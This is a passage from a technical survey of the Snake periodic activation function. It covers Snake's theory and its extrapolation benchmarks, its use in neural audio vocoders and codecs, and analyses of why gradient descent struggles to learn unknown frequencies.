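$$\mathrm{Snake}_a(x)=x+\frac{\sin^2(ax)}{a}.$$

The identity $\sin^2\theta=\frac12(1-\cos2\theta)$ turns this into

$$\mathrm{Snake}_a(x)=x-\frac{1}{2a}\cos(2ax)+\frac{1}{2a}.$$

The ripple repeats every $\pi/a$ and measures $1/a$ from trough to crest, so a larger $a$ makes the ripple shorter and shallower. Snake's slope is $1+\sin(2ax)$, which lies between 0 and 2 for every $a$, so the function never decreases and is level only at isolated points. When Ziyin and colleagues trained a four-layer network on MNIST, the training error fell faster with Snake than with sine or ReLU.

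In a network with one hidden layer, the lines and the ripples add up separately:

$$\sum_i v_i\,\mathrm{Snake}_a(w_ix+b_i)=\Big(\sum_i v_iw_i\Big)x+\text{constant}-\frac{1}{2a}\sum_i v_i\cos\left(2a(w_ix+b_i)\right).$$

Outside the training window, such a network continues as a set of waves around a straight line, much like Godfrey and Gashler's model with its separate trend. The angular frequencies, $2a|w_i|$, depend on the weights, so training still has to find them, and monotonicity does not obviously help. With Snake's cosine, as with a sine unit, gradient descent can still settle in one of the shallow minima that Parascandolo and colleagues described.

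The functions $x+\sin x$ and $x+\cos x$ also never decrease, and an earlier automated search had found both among the best activation functions. Ziyin and colleagues compared $x+\sin x$ with Snake near zero, where most of a unit's inputs lie at the start of training:

$$x+\sin x=2x-\frac{x^3}{6}+\dots,\qquad x+\sin^2x=x+x^2-\frac{x^4}{3}+\dots$$

Near zero, the first nonlinear term is $x^2$ for Snake but only $-x^3/6$ for $x+\sin x$. Ziyin and colleagues hypothesised that this stronger bend makes Snake better at approximating functions. The two functions are the same curve with a different origin and scale. At zero, $x+\sin x$ is at its steepest and almost straight, whereas Snake is at its most curved. Trainable biases can shift the origin, so the choice affects where training starts but not what the network can represent. Ziyin and colleagues left the question of which variant works best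 to larger experiments.

### Initial weights and the choice of a

Close to zero, Snake is roughly the identity function. A unit with $d$ inputs of variance 1 therefore needs weights of variance $1/d$ to keep the variance at 1, and a uniform draw from between $-\sqrt{3/d}$ and $\sqrt{3/d}$ provides this. The ripple adds a little more. With normally distributed inputs, Snake's output has variance

$$\sigma_a^2=1+\frac{\left(1-e^{-4a^2}\right)^2}{8a^2}.$$

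This peaks at about 1.20 when $a$ is about 0.56. Ziyin and colleagues suggest dividing the output by $\sigma_a$ in deep networks. This correction made a 101-layer image network train faster and improved its accuracy.

"Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It" recommends setting Snake's parameter $a$ between 0.2 and 0.56 for ordinary tasks, with 0.5 as the default, and usually between 5 and 50 for periodic ones. At $a=0.5$ the periodic part has a period of $2\pi$, so inputs between −2 and 2 cover less than two-thirds of a cycle, and the activation is little more than a bent line. At $a=10$ the same inputs cover about 13 cycles. With $a=10$ and a single input variable, the paper's suggested initial weights give the first layer angular frequencies of up to about 35, close to SIREN's 30.

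The parameter $a$ sets the bandwidth, as $\sigma$ and $\omega_0$ do in the earlier designs, so the user again needs a rough idea of the frequencies in the data. In a test on $\sin x+\frac14\sin4x$, a network with $a=1$ treated the faster wave as noise, while one with $a=16$ appeared to learn it. Ziyin and colleagues also proposed learning $a$ during training but did not study this in detail.

### The universal extrapolation theorem

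No finite ReLU or tanh network can continue a nonconstant periodic function forever. But Ziyin and colleagues prove that, for any piecewise smooth periodic function $f$, there are one-hidden-layer Snake networks of increasing width whose outputs converge to $f$ along the whole real line. If $f$ is continuous, the convergence is uniform, so for any chosen error, a wide enough network stays within that error of $f$ everywhere.

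The theorem follows from Fourier series, because two Snake units can produce an exact cosine:

$$1-a\left[\mathrm{Snake}_a(x)+\mathrm{Snake}_a(-x)\right]=\cos(2ax).$$

The two linear terms cancel and the two periodic terms add. Each harmonic in a Fourier series has a cosine and a sine, so four units per harmonic are enough.

The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent finds them. The construction uses exact harmonics and lines that cancel perfectly, but trained weights are always slightly off. An error in frequency causes phase drift, and a leftover slope of 0.001 moves the prediction by 1 after 1,000 units of input. As Ziyin and colleagues note, the theorem also covers sine, cosine and $x+\sin x$, so it gives no reason to prefer Snake over these functions.

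### Images, temperatures and a sine wave

A Snake network with $a=10$ found the right frequency for the sine wave that the ReLU and tanh networks had failed to continue, both in the gap in the data and beyond the training window, though its amplitude was slightly off. In another test, networks were trained on $\sin(0.1x)$ with added noise, from 1 to 100, or about 1.6 periods. Over the next 200 steps, the Snake network predicted the wave much better than a recurrent network with ReLU units.

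Snake was also tested on an ordinary task, classifying the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten classes. In ResNet-18, an image network with about 10 million weights, Snake learned about as fast as ReLU and reached a similar accuracy, while sine did about as well as tanh. In the larger ResNet-101, Snake reached 94.1% accuracy, level with the best alternatives. These results are evidence that Snake is a practical general activation, but not that it has a periodic bias, since the $a$ recommended for such tasks keeps most inputs within a single cycle.

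The first test on real periodic data used weekly average temperatures from Minamitorishima, a Japanese island in the Pacific, from April 2008 onwards. The networks had two hidden layers of 100 units, and training adjusted $a$. The Snake network fitted the data almost perfectly and continued the yearly cycle with the correct period. The ReLU and tanh networks fitted the data poorly and did not continue the cycle.

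The second task used only 25 measurements of one person's body temperature, taken at irregular times over ten days, with none between midnight and 8 a.m. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 units. Twenty days after the last measurement, the ReLU and tanh networks predicted temperatures above 39°C, while the Snake network stayed in the normal range of 35.5 to 37.5°C. Averaged by hour over 30 days, the Snake network's predictions peaked at about 4 p.m. and were lowest at about 4 a.m., matching the known daily rhythm.

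Ziyin and colleagues consider the 4 a.m. minimum especially significant because the network had no data from that part of the night. But a simple wave with a 24-hour period that peaks at 4 p.m. must reach its minimum at 4 a.m. They had no test set for this task and judged the predictions against general medical knowledge. On both temperature tasks, they compared Snake with other activation functions, but not with a network that received the known yearly or daily period as an input.

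### The market forecast

The period is much less certain in economic data. Ziyin and colleagues trained networks on about 6,300 daily values of the Wilshire 5000, an index of the total value of the US stock market, from January 1995 to January 2020. They tested the networks on data from February to May 2020. Snake had a mean squared error of 0.0089, compared with 0.0113 for ReLU, 0.0161 for Swish and 0.0236 for sine. Four versions of the statistical method ARIMA had errors between 0.0215 and 0.0306.

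The test covers four months of a single market, including the crash at the start of the pandemic, so a model that predicted a decline for any reason had an advantage. Snake's error varied by only 0.0002 over five training runs, but all five were tested on the same four months.

Snake was the only method that predicted a recession during the test period and after it. Ziyin and colleagues suggested that it had learned the long-term economic cycle, which they put at eight to ten years. When they extended the forecast to 2023, the model predicted a global recession from May 2020 to around early 2022. They took this as a sign that COVID-19 might not be the only or main cause of the downturn.

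The index instead rose in each of the last three quarters of 2020 and closed the year at a record 39,081.44, up 20.82%, according to Wilshire, the company behind it. It gained another 26.70% in 2021, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Institutional Investors See Strong Returns in 2021*. The two gains compound to about 53%. The bad year was 2022, when the forecast recession should already have been ending. The title of Wilshire Indexes' *2022 performance review* describes that year as an "annus horribilis".

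The training set contained many daily values, but its 25 years covered only about three cycles of eight to ten years. Three rises and falls of different lengths and causes can look like a wave, and a network with a periodic activation will then continue it. The same periodic bias correctly predicted the island's temperature, where the Earth's orbit guarantees the cycle, but here it produced a confident forecast of a downturn that did not happen.

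### Snake inside audio models

Snake has been more successful in generating sound. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) describe it in *HARP* as a standard activation for this purpose. Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) introduced it to the field in *BigVGAN* with a vocoder, a network that turns a mel spectrogram into a waveform. (A mel spectrogram records how much energy a sound has in each frequency band over time.) They replaced the Leaky ReLU activations of an existing vocoder with Snake and trained a separate $a$ for each channel, meaning each hidden signal in a layer.

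In these models, Snake takes a hidden feature $h(t)$ as input and outputs $h+\sin^2(ah)/a$. The second term repeats as $h$ grows, not as time passes, so a constant $h$ gives a constant output. If $h$ is a wave, Snake adds even harmonics to it, by the same Bessel expansion that describes the deeper layers of SIREN. The table gives the strength of each frequency when $h(t)=\sin\omega t$.

| Activation | $\omega$ | $2\omega$ | $4\omega$ | $6\omega$ | $8\omega$ |
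|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Snake, $a=1$ | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.00002 |
| Snake, $a=3$ | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

ReLU also creates even harmonics, but always in the same proportions. With Snake, training can change the proportions by adjusting $a$. This is useful for voices and instruments, whose sounds consist largely of harmonics, but it does not make the network continue a pattern in time.

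Lee and colleagues use "extrapolation" to mean handling kinds of sound that were absent from training. They trained on speech and tested on music. Listeners rated how similar each output was to the original on a five-point scale, and real recordings scored 4.57. The table compares three versions of the 14-million-weight model. The filter is meant to reduce aliasing, a type of distortion. PESQ is an automatic score of speech quality, and the periodicity error measures faults in the voice's repetition.

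| Version | Similarity, music | PESQ, clean speech | Periodicity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snake with filter | 4.20 | 3.57 | 0.130 |
| Snake without filter | 4.15 | 3.47 | 0.135 |
| Leaky ReLU without filter | 4.12 | 3.35 | 0.140 |

The differences in listeners' ratings are statistically significant but small. Snake accounts for 0.03 points and the filter for 0.05. A version with 112 million weights was rated 4.26, so increasing the size raised the rating about as much as both changes together. Quality got worse when Lee and colleagues used Snake in the discriminators, the networks that learn to tell generated sound from real sound.

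They also tried giving the generator the time as an input, encoded as sines and cosines of the position in the clip. Training clips lasted only about 0.3 seconds, and the network failed on longer ones.

### Snake in audio codecs

Snake brought larger gains in audio codecs, which compress a recording into a short code and reconstruct it. In *High-Fidelity Audio Compression with Improved RVQGAN*, Kumar, Seetharaman and colleagues (2023) present the Descript audio codec, which reduces recordings to about a ninetieth of their size. Replacing Snake with ReLU had the largest effect of the architectural changes they tested. It lowered the signal-to-distortion ratio, which measures how closely the new waveform matches the original, from 9.12 to 6.92 decibels. A Snake model with 31 million weights instead of 76 million still scored 8.72. But on a measure that compares only the strength of each frequency,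 the ReLU model did as well as the smaller Snake models, which suggests that Snake mainly improved how well the waves aligned with the original.

Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SpecTokenizer*, found a similar effect in a codec that works on a sound's spectrum rather than its waveform. Replacing Snake with ReLU lowered the signal-to-distortion ratio from 10.47 to 8.88 decibels and PESQ from 3.47 to 3.15. A speech recogniser's word error rate rose only slightly, from 2.74% to 2.81%.

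Many audio models now use a variant, SnakeBeta, with separate parameters for the frequency and the size of the ripple:

$$x+\frac{\sin^2(\alpha x)}{\beta}.$$

The voice converter *vec2wav 2.0* (2024) adapts $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the speaker it imitates. The slope of SnakeBeta is $1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\sin(2\alpha x)$, which is negative for some $x$ if $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$. SnakeBeta therefore lacks the guarantee of monotonicity that was the original argument for Snake, but researchers have still trained large audio models with it.

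### Aliasing

Digital sound cannot represent frequencies above half its sampling rate. At 44,100 samples a second, the limit is 22,050 hertz. If an activation adds a 40,000-hertz component to a 10,000-hertz wave, that component has the same samples as a 4,100-hertz wave, a false frequency called an alias, which is out of tune with the original. Hidden layers often have lower sampling rates, so their limits are lower.

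BigVGAN's remedy is to double the sampling rate, apply Snake, filter out the frequencies that are too high, and return to the old rate. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aliasing-Free Neural Audio Synthesis*, add a second step. They treat the signal as a straight line between neighbouring samples $x_{t-1}$ and $x_t$, and average the activation along that line. With $\Delta=x_t-x_{t-1}$, the average of SnakeBeta is

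$$y_t=\frac{x_t+x_{t-1}}{2}+\frac{1}{2\beta}-\frac{\cos\left(\alpha(x_t+x_{t-1})\right)}{2\beta}\cdot\frac{\sin(\alpha\Delta)}{\alpha\Delta}.$$

If neighbouring samples are almost equal, the last factor is close to 1, and the formula gives ordinary SnakeBeta at their midpoint. If they are far apart, the factor is close to 0, so the ripple fades where the samples are too sparse to represent it.

Gu and colleagues measured aliasing on synthetic notes and asked listeners to compare versions of a vocoder on singing, with scores from −3 to 3 relative to the full method. In the table, lower aliasing figures are better. ELU is a smoother variant of ReLU.

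| Activation | Aliasing (decibels) | Listeners' score |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU | −25.3 | −1.45 |
| ELU | −44.8 | −0.93 |
| SnakeBeta | −39.6 | −0.52 |
| SnakeBeta with averaging | −42.3 | −0.38 |
| SnakeBeta with averaging and doubled rate | −46.0 | 0 |

ELU produced less aliasing than plain SnakeBeta, but listeners preferred SnakeBeta. Aliasing therefore cannot explain the whole difference between activations. Something about SnakeBeta's shape seems to help with singing, but none of these comparisons isolates the effect of its periodicity.

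The filter's benefit can also be slight. *UMelCodec* (Du, Ai and Ling, 2026) applies filtered SnakeBeta to features of spectrogram frames in a codec that runs at 325 bits per second. The codec scored 3.80 with the filter and 3.76 without it on ViSQOL, an automatic quality score with a maximum of about 5. The paper does not test another activation in place of SnakeBeta.

These methods take extra time and memory. The full method of Gu and colleagues took nearly twice as long on an ordinary processor as plain SnakeBeta. Casebeer, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *A Generative-First Neural Audio Autoencoder* that Snake was the memory bottleneck in their codec even without such additions. They replaced Snake with ELU in the encoder and kept a more efficient version of it in the decoder, which reduces $ax$ to its remainder within one period of the ripple and replaces $\sin^2$ with a polynomial.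 With these and many other design changes, the codec matched the Descript codec's quality at 15% of its code rate.

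## Benchmarks of periodic extrapolation, 2022

Ziyin and colleagues had tested Snake's extrapolation on only a few signals. Belcak and Wattenhofer tested it on a large set of randomly generated ones and compared it with sine networks, recurrent networks and a search over possible periods. They released the signals and code as PERKIT, a toolkit for studying periodicity in neural networks. In their results, Snake extrapolated worse than plain sine, recurrent networks beat both, and the search did best. Faults in the study make some of these comparisons less certain than they look.

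### Three levels of task

Belcak and Wattenhofer number their three tasks by difficulty. Level 1 is fitting a signal inside the training window, level 2 is extrapolating it when its period is roughly known, and level 3 is extrapolating it when the period is unknown. In their experience, models that succeed at one level generally succeed at the easier ones but often fail at the harder ones.

Two tests of gated recurrent unit (GRU) networks showed that their ability to continue a periodic signal depended on the input. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries forward an internal summary of what it has read. With the time $x$ as its input, the GRU network recovered a periodic signal from noisy samples between $-5\pi$ and $5\pi$, but it failed to continue the signal outside that window, even after training without noise. The second test used the signal's own recent values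 as input, and each prediction became part of the next input. After training on times from 0 to $12\pi$, the network continued the signal fairly well up to $23\pi$, though less accurately as it went on.

### Signals and scores

PERKIT builds its signals from five basic waves: square, sawtooth, sine, tangent and a repeating polynomial curve. In the main experiments, each signal combined three of these by addition or multiplication. Belcak and Wattenhofer generated ten random variants of each combination and adjusted the frequencies so that each combined signal had a period between 0.5 and 1. They scaled the signals to lie between −1 and 1.

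The training data covered five periods on each side of zero, with 100 samples per period, and the test data covered the next five periods on each side. Two periods are enough to determine a periodic signal, so a shortage of data cannot explain the failures.

The feedforward networks, which map $x$ directly to an output, had 64 hidden units. Adding more did not improve their extrapolation. Earlier researchers had attributed the difficulty of training networks with sine activations to local minima, so Belcak and Wattenhofer trained every model with six variants of gradient descent (SGD, RMSprop, Adam, AdaMax, AdaDelta and Nadam). They found no significant differences between the variants and pooled the results.

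The mean squared error can be a misleading score here. If a model predicts a perfect sine wave half a cycle late, its error is four times that of a flat line, although it has learned the shape. Belcak and Wattenhofer therefore also calculated the error after correcting the prediction in one of three ways:

- For a shift, they moved the prediction by a fixed extra amount in each successive period.
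- For a speedup, they stretched or compressed the whole prediction, replacing $y'(x)$ with $y'(x(1+w))$.
- For an acceleration, they changed the amount of stretching from one period to the next.

In each case they tried 21 values of the correction between −0.05 and 0.05 and kept the one with the smallest error.

### The results

The table gives the uncorrected mean squared errors. The noise had a variance of 0.15, and the LSTM is another type of recurrent network.

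| Model | Clean signals | Noisy signals | Signals with a trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine | 0.209 | 0.338 | 0.338 |
| Cosine | 0.245 | 0.373 | 0.373 |
| Sine plus cosine | 0.319 | 0.358 | 0.520 |
| $x+\sin x$ | 5.095 | 0.399 | 0.486 |
| $x+\cos x$ | 4.662 | 0.257 | 0.342 |
| Snake, fixed $a$ | 0.375 | 0.391 | 0.441 |
| Snake, learned $a$ | 0.391 | 0.435 | 0.498 |
| Simple recurrent network | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.081 |
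| GRU | 0.071 | 0.072 | 0.026 |
| LSTM | 0.076 | 0.073 | 0.366 |
| Search: BAYES | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.006 |
| Search: N-FITTEST | 0.048 | 0.045 | 0.006 |
| Search: PARETO | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.006 |

On clean signals, which stay between −1 and 1, Snake's error of 0.375 means its predictions were typically off by about 0.6. Learning $a$ made the result slightly worse. The best search had an error 35% below that of the GRU network, but its predictions were still typically off by about 0.2.

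Small frequency errors do not explain Snake's failure. The best of the three corrections lowered Snake's score only from 0.264 to 0.261 on an error measure that accounts for distance from the training window. The GRU network's score fell from 0.072 to 0.061, mostly because its predictions ran slightly too fast or too slow.

### What happened to Snake's frequencies

In the simplest test, the network was a single Snake unit and the target was a Snake curve with $a=1$. The unit's $a$ started between 0.7 and 1.3. After training, most runs settled at a local minimum near their starting value, and only a small minority reached 1.

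Larger networks failed differently. Belcak and Wattenhofer trained 40 networks with 128 Snake units each, whose frequencies $a$ started between 1 and 6, and found that training tended to raise them. As $a$ grows, Snake's ripple gets shallower and the activation approaches a straight line. The networks fit the training points with these nearly straight units, much as a ReLU network would. The universal extrapolation theorem guarantees that weights corresponding to the signal's Fourier series exist, but training did not find them.

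### Searching for the period

The search trains a population of small networks, each with its own fixed guess $p$ at the period. In each network, 60 ReLU units learn the cycle from $x$ modulo $p$, one linear unit learns the trend, and a final linear layer combines the two. The version called N-FITTEST works as follows:

1. Create eight networks with guesses evenly spaced from 0.5 to 1.
2. Train each network on 80% of the training data and measure its error on the other 20%.
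3. Select the seven networks with the smallest errors. If they descend from fewer than three of the original eight, add the best networks from other lines of descent.
4. For neighbouring guesses $p_1<p_2$ in this group, with errors $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, make a new guess
$$p=p_1+\frac{\ell_1}{\ell_1+\ell_2}(p_2-p_1).$$
5. Give the new guess to a copy of one parent network, train the copy, and add it to the population. Repeat from step 3 for ten generations.

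For example, if two parent networks have guesses of 0.714 and 0.786 with errors of 0.01 and 0.03, the new guess is 0.732, a quarter of the way from the better guess to the worse one. Copying a parent's weights sped up training but did not consistently improve accuracy. PARETO chooses the parents at random, favouring networks with smaller errors. BAYES uses Bayesian optimisation, a standard method for choosing the next guess from the results of earlier ones.

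The search uses only data from the training window, where a wrong period still produces a poor fit. If $p$ is 1% too long, the cycles are misaligned by 5% of a period at the edge of the window, and the network cannot fit them all. Unlike gradient descent on a single frequency, the search compares candidate periods across the whole range.

The searches took 12 to 15% more time than training a Snake network with fixed $a$, and 40 to 44% less time than training one with learned $a$.

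However, the search had a large advantage. Belcak and Wattenhofer gave it the exact range from which they drew the true periods, 0.5 to 1. At least one of its eight evenly spaced guesses was therefore always within about 7% of the true period. By their own definitions, this is closer to level 2 than to level 3. They mention that N-FITTEST and PARETO differed greatly in performance when the range was wide enough to contain several multiples of the period, but give no figures. The small networks also had separate parts for a cycle and a linear trend, the components of the test signals.

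### How the recurrent networks made predictions

The recurrent networks had a different advantage. They worked from the last seven samples, which cover 7% of a period, and did not need to know the time. For a sine wave with samples a distance $d$ apart, two values are enough to calculate the next one exactly:

$$y_{t+1}=2\cos(\omega d)\,y_t-y_{t-1}.$$

A network that learns this rule can continue the wave without representing its period. The rule does not help with a square wave, which stays level for 50 samples at a time, because seven equal values are not enough to predict when the next jump will come. Belcak and Wattenhofer likewise found that recurrent networks extrapolate badly when the recent past is not a reliable guide to what comes next.

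Powell and colleagues describe such forecasting as autoregressive pattern matching and do not count it as extrapolation. The distinction matters in practice because a function of $x$ can predict any future moment directly and learn from irregular measurements, whereas a recurrent network of this kind must predict one step at a time, and its errors can accumulate.

### Problems with the numbers

The published tables contain apparent mistakes. The sine and cosine rows are identical in all five measures, both for noisy signals and for signals with a trend, so at least one set must be wrong. The simple recurrent network's rows for clean signals and for signals with a trend are nearly identical. Belcak and Wattenhofer write that noise made the feedforward networks noticeably worse, but in their tables the error of $x+\sin x$ fell from 5.095 on clean signals to 0.399 on noisy ones. Since that activation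 is a shifted and rescaled Snake, its very high error on clean signals probably comes from failed training, not from a limit on what the network can represent.

The definition of the distance-adjusted error is also unclear. Belcak and Wattenhofer say that it gives less weight to distant points, but the printed formula gives them more. The formula's weight never exceeds one half in this experiment, yet most of the adjusted errors are between 70% and 100% of the unadjusted ones, so the tables must come from a different formula.

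A more serious problem is that the tables do not include the error of a constant prediction. A tangent wave rises towards infinity once per period, so after scaling, a signal that contains one can be almost flat everywhere else, and a constant would then score very well. If a prediction oscillates as strongly as the signal but is unrelated to it, its error is twice that of the best constant. Part of the gap between sine networks and recurrent networks could therefore come from flatter predictions rather than better learning of the pattern. Scaling may also explain why the searches had smaller errors on signals with a trend, since the trend takes up much of the range from −1 to 1 and leaves a smaller wave to predict.

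Powell and colleagues avoided this problem in their later test, on a separate set of signals, by dividing each error by the target's average distance from its mean. A score of 1 therefore means that a model did no better than always predicting the mean.

Belcak and Wattenhofer do not state the fixed value of $a$ they used in the benchmark, so it is also unclear how well it suited the signals. But other researchers have also found that Snake extrapolates poorly. In a separate test in 2022, Robin and colleagues set $a$ to 27.5, within the recommended range, and their modified sine network beat Snake and other methods by several orders of magnitude at long distances. *FAN* (2024), which proposes a network layer with built-in sines and cosines, reports that Snake can fit periodic functions to some extent but has limited success outside the training window.

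### An earlier comparison with the opposite result

Ziyin and colleagues had found that Snake beat a recurrent network at continuing a noisy sine wave. Both networks had about 3,000 weights, and each training step took the recurrent network more than ten times as long. They added this test after a reviewer called the lack of a thorough comparison with recurrent networks a significant shortcoming of their paper. In their reply to NeurIPS, which published the paper, they argued that Snake did not need to compete with recurrent networks, which handle only sequences in time. A feedforward network with Snake can also learn a function of two variables, such as $\sin x+\sin z$. The reviewer still wanted a more thorough comparison.

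Arvind and Mama (2021), in *[Re] Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions*, repeated the test with 200 training steps, or about three periods, and 100 test steps. With $a=30$, the Snake network reproduced the wave's frequency and amplitude almost perfectly, while the recurrent network's predictions were noisy. In another test, on a noiseless sine wave, Snake's prediction drifted away from the target outside the training window, which they attributed to the small amount of training data.

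The two sets of results are largely compatible. Ziyin and colleagues, like Arvind and Mama, used a single slow sine wave. Where the original paper left out details, Arvind and Mama searched for settings that reproduced its results, trying values of $a$ from 1 to 30. Their success shows that Snake can continue a simple wave with suitable settings. Belcak and Wattenhofer used one network design for many complicated signals and tested it further from the training data.

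The effect of noise is harder to reconcile between the two tests. In the test by Ziyin and colleagues, the recurrent network got worse as the noise increased, as expected of a method that works from recent values. In PERKIT, the GRU network's error rose only from 0.071 to 0.072, even though the noise had a standard deviation of 0.39 and a sine wave of height 1 changes by at most 0.06 between samples. Nearly flat predictions would explain this, but the published figures don't include the error of a constant prediction, which is needed to check.

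## Learning an unknown frequency by gradient descent, 2021 to 2026

In the PERKIT benchmark, searching over candidate periods worked far better than adjusting frequencies by gradient descent. Parascandolo and colleagues had attributed the difficulty of gradient descent to the shape of the loss, which has one deep minimum among many shallow ones. We can calculate this shape for a single wave, and it also explains which remedies work.

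### The error at each trial frequency

Let the target be a noiseless wave of height 1 and angular frequency $\omega^*$, observed over a window of length $R$ that holds several cycles. A model tries the frequency $\omega$ and fits the amplitude $A$ and the phase as well as it can. The best phase lines the two waves up at the middle of the window. The average product of the two unit waves is then about $\frac12\,\mathrm{sinc}(u)$, where

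$$u=\frac{(\omega-\omega^*)R}{2},\qquad \mathrm{sinc}(u)=\frac{\sin u}{u}.$$

The mean squared error is therefore about $\frac12-A\,\mathrm{sinc}(u)+\frac12A^2$. The best amplitude is $A=\mathrm{sinc}(u)$, which leaves

$$E(\omega)\approx\frac12\left[1-\mathrm{sinc}^2\left(\frac{(\omega-\omega^*)R}{2}\right)\right].$$

The error is 0 at the true frequency and rises to ½, the error of always predicting zero, at a distance of $2\pi/R$ on either side, where the trial wave completes exactly one cycle more or fewer than the target across the window. Beyond this valley, the error only ripples slightly below ½. The first ripple has a minimum of 0.476 at a distance of about $9/R$ from the true frequency, and the next has a minimum of 0.492.

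| Distance from $\omega^*$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, $R=10$ | 0 | 0.040 | 0.146 | 0.279 | 0.440 | 0.471 | 0.476 |
| Error, $R=20$ | 0 | 0.146 | 0.397 | 0.499 | 0.476 | 0.482 | 0.499 |

Suppose the true frequency is 2 and training starts at 2.5. With $R=10$, gradient descent reaches 2. With $R=20$, it stops at about 2.45, at the bottom of the first ripple in the error. Doubling the window quadruples the error from a small mistake in the frequency, so the data determine the frequency more precisely. But it also halves the width of the valley around the true frequency, from 0.63 to 0.31 on each side. If the starting frequency is chosen at random between 1.5 and 15, it usually has about a 9% chance of falling in the valley with $R=10$ and a 5% chance with $R=20$.

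The width of the valley depends on the length of the window, not the number of samples in it. *Understanding the Lomb-Scargle Periodogram* (VanderPlas, 2017) shows this for the equivalent problem in astronomy. Sampling the same window more densely improves the estimate without making the valley harder to find.

When a unit's frequency lies outside the valley in the loss around the true frequency, its best amplitude is close to zero. The slope of the loss with respect to the unit's frequency is proportional to its amplitude, so a unit with the wrong frequency tends to lose amplitude, and its frequency then hardly changes. *Quantum Sinusoidal Neural Networks* (2024) reports that a high proportion of training runs with sine networks ended in local minima far worse than the best solution. Statisticians have long known about this problem. *Estimation methods for elementary chirp model parameters*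 (2022) cites work by Rice and Rosenblatt on the many local minima around the true frequency, and notes that iterative methods therefore need a starting value close to it.

### Phase drift

Reaching the bottom of the valley is not enough for distant extrapolation, because noise and incomplete training leave a small error in the frequency. If a prediction has the right height but is out of step with a unit sine by a phase error $\varphi$, its mean squared error over a cycle is

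$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12-\cos\varphi=1-\cos\varphi.$$

Always predicting the mean gives an error of ½, so the wave is a worse prediction than a flat line once $\varphi$ exceeds $\pi/3$, a sixth of a cycle. If the frequency is wrong by a fraction $\epsilon$, the phase error after $n$ periods is $2\pi n\epsilon$, which reaches $\pi/3$ after $1/(6\epsilon)$ periods. For a 1% frequency error, that is about 17 periods.

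| Periods after the waves were in step | 5 | 10 | 17 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error, frequency 1% off | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

If the learned frequency is off by 1%, the prediction slips by a whole cycle after 100 periods and briefly matches the data again. With an error of 0.1%, which is less than a minute and a half for a daily cycle, the wave predicts the data better than the mean does for 167 periods.

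VanderPlas gives an approximate formula for the uncertainty of a frequency in cycles per unit of input, $\frac1R\sqrt{2/(N\Sigma^2)}$, where $R$ is the length of the observation window, $N$ is the number of samples and $\Sigma$ is the signal-to-noise ratio. With three periods in the window, 100 samples and a signal-to-noise ratio of 10, the typical error is about 0.5%, and the forecast is useful for about 35 periods. Observing for twice as long at the same sampling rate extends this to about 100 periods. These figures assume that the fit has reached the correct minimum of the loss.

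### Periodic functions of many inputs

Several theorems prove that periodic functions are hard to learn, but in most of them the unknown is the wave's direction rather than its frequency. In *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2016), the target is $\psi(w^*\cdot x)$, where $x$ has $d$ coordinates and $\psi$ has period 1. The length of $w^*$ sets the wave's frequency, and the direction of $w^*$, which is drawn at random, sets the wave's direction. The inputs follow a smooth distribution such as a Gaussian.

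Shamir studies how much the gradient at a given setting of the weights depends on the direction of $w^*$. For Gaussian inputs, the variance of the gradient across directions shrinks exponentially in the smaller of the input dimension and the squared frequency. If both are moderately large, gradient descent follows almost the same path whatever the target is. The result holds for any differentiable model, including a large network, so a better architecture does not help.

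The obstacle here is that the loss is mostly flat, not that it has many local minima. With two Gaussian inputs, a cosine target and a cosine model, the loss has a maximum at zero and minima at $w^*$ and $-w^*$, and it is almost flat elsewhere. The ripples in the earlier calculation come from the sharp ends of the window. A Gaussian distribution fades out gradually, which removes the ripples but leaves almost no gradient for the search to follow.

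Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021), in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, extended the difficulty from gradient descent to every efficient algorithm. Their target is a single cosine unit with a small amount of noise,

$$y=\cos(2\pi\gamma\,w\cdot x)+\xi,\qquad |\xi|\le\beta,$$

where $w$ is an unknown direction and the inputs are Gaussian. They assume that the frequency $\gamma$ is at least $2\sqrt d$ and that the noise limit $\beta$ shrinks no faster than some power of $1/d$. An algorithm that predicted $y$ even slightly better than a constant, in a time that grows only polynomially with $d$, would then yield a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems. Cryptographers widely believe that no such algorithm exists, and base encryption methods on that belief. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) carries the argument over to ReLU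 networks with one hidden layer, by constructing networks that are periodic over a limited range.

The result depends on the noise. If the noise is exponentially small, an algorithm that searches for integer relations among the data can recover the direction from only $d+1$ samples in polynomial time. It finds the number of whole cycles lost in taking the cosine at each sample, which leaves only linear equations to solve.

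The frequency of a signal in time can still be found by trying every candidate. With one input, the only directions are forwards and backwards, and a cosine is the same in both, so only the frequency itself is unknown. Covering the range from 1.5 to 15 in steps of $\pi/R$ takes about 43 trials when $R=10$, whereas a grid with 43 values along each of ten dimensions would have about $2\times10^{16}$ points. Similarly, the exhaustive algorithm of Song and colleagues runs in time $\exp(O(d\log(\gamma/\beta)))$, which is exponential in the number of inputs $d$ but only polynomial in $\gamma/\beta$ when $d=1$.

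Takhanov, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Descent Fails to Learn High-frequency Functions and Modular Arithmetic*, studied targets of the form $\psi(ax)$ with a single input $x$ and with $a$ drawn from the whole numbers 0 to $A-1$. They proved that the variance of the gradient falls roughly as $1/\sqrt A$ or faster, so the gradient carries little information about $a$ when $A$ is enormous. Gradient descent therefore needs substantially more than about $A^{1/6}$ steps to tell the frequencies apart. For a million candidate frequencies, $A^{1/6}$ is only 10, so the theorem rules out little at ordinary frequencies.

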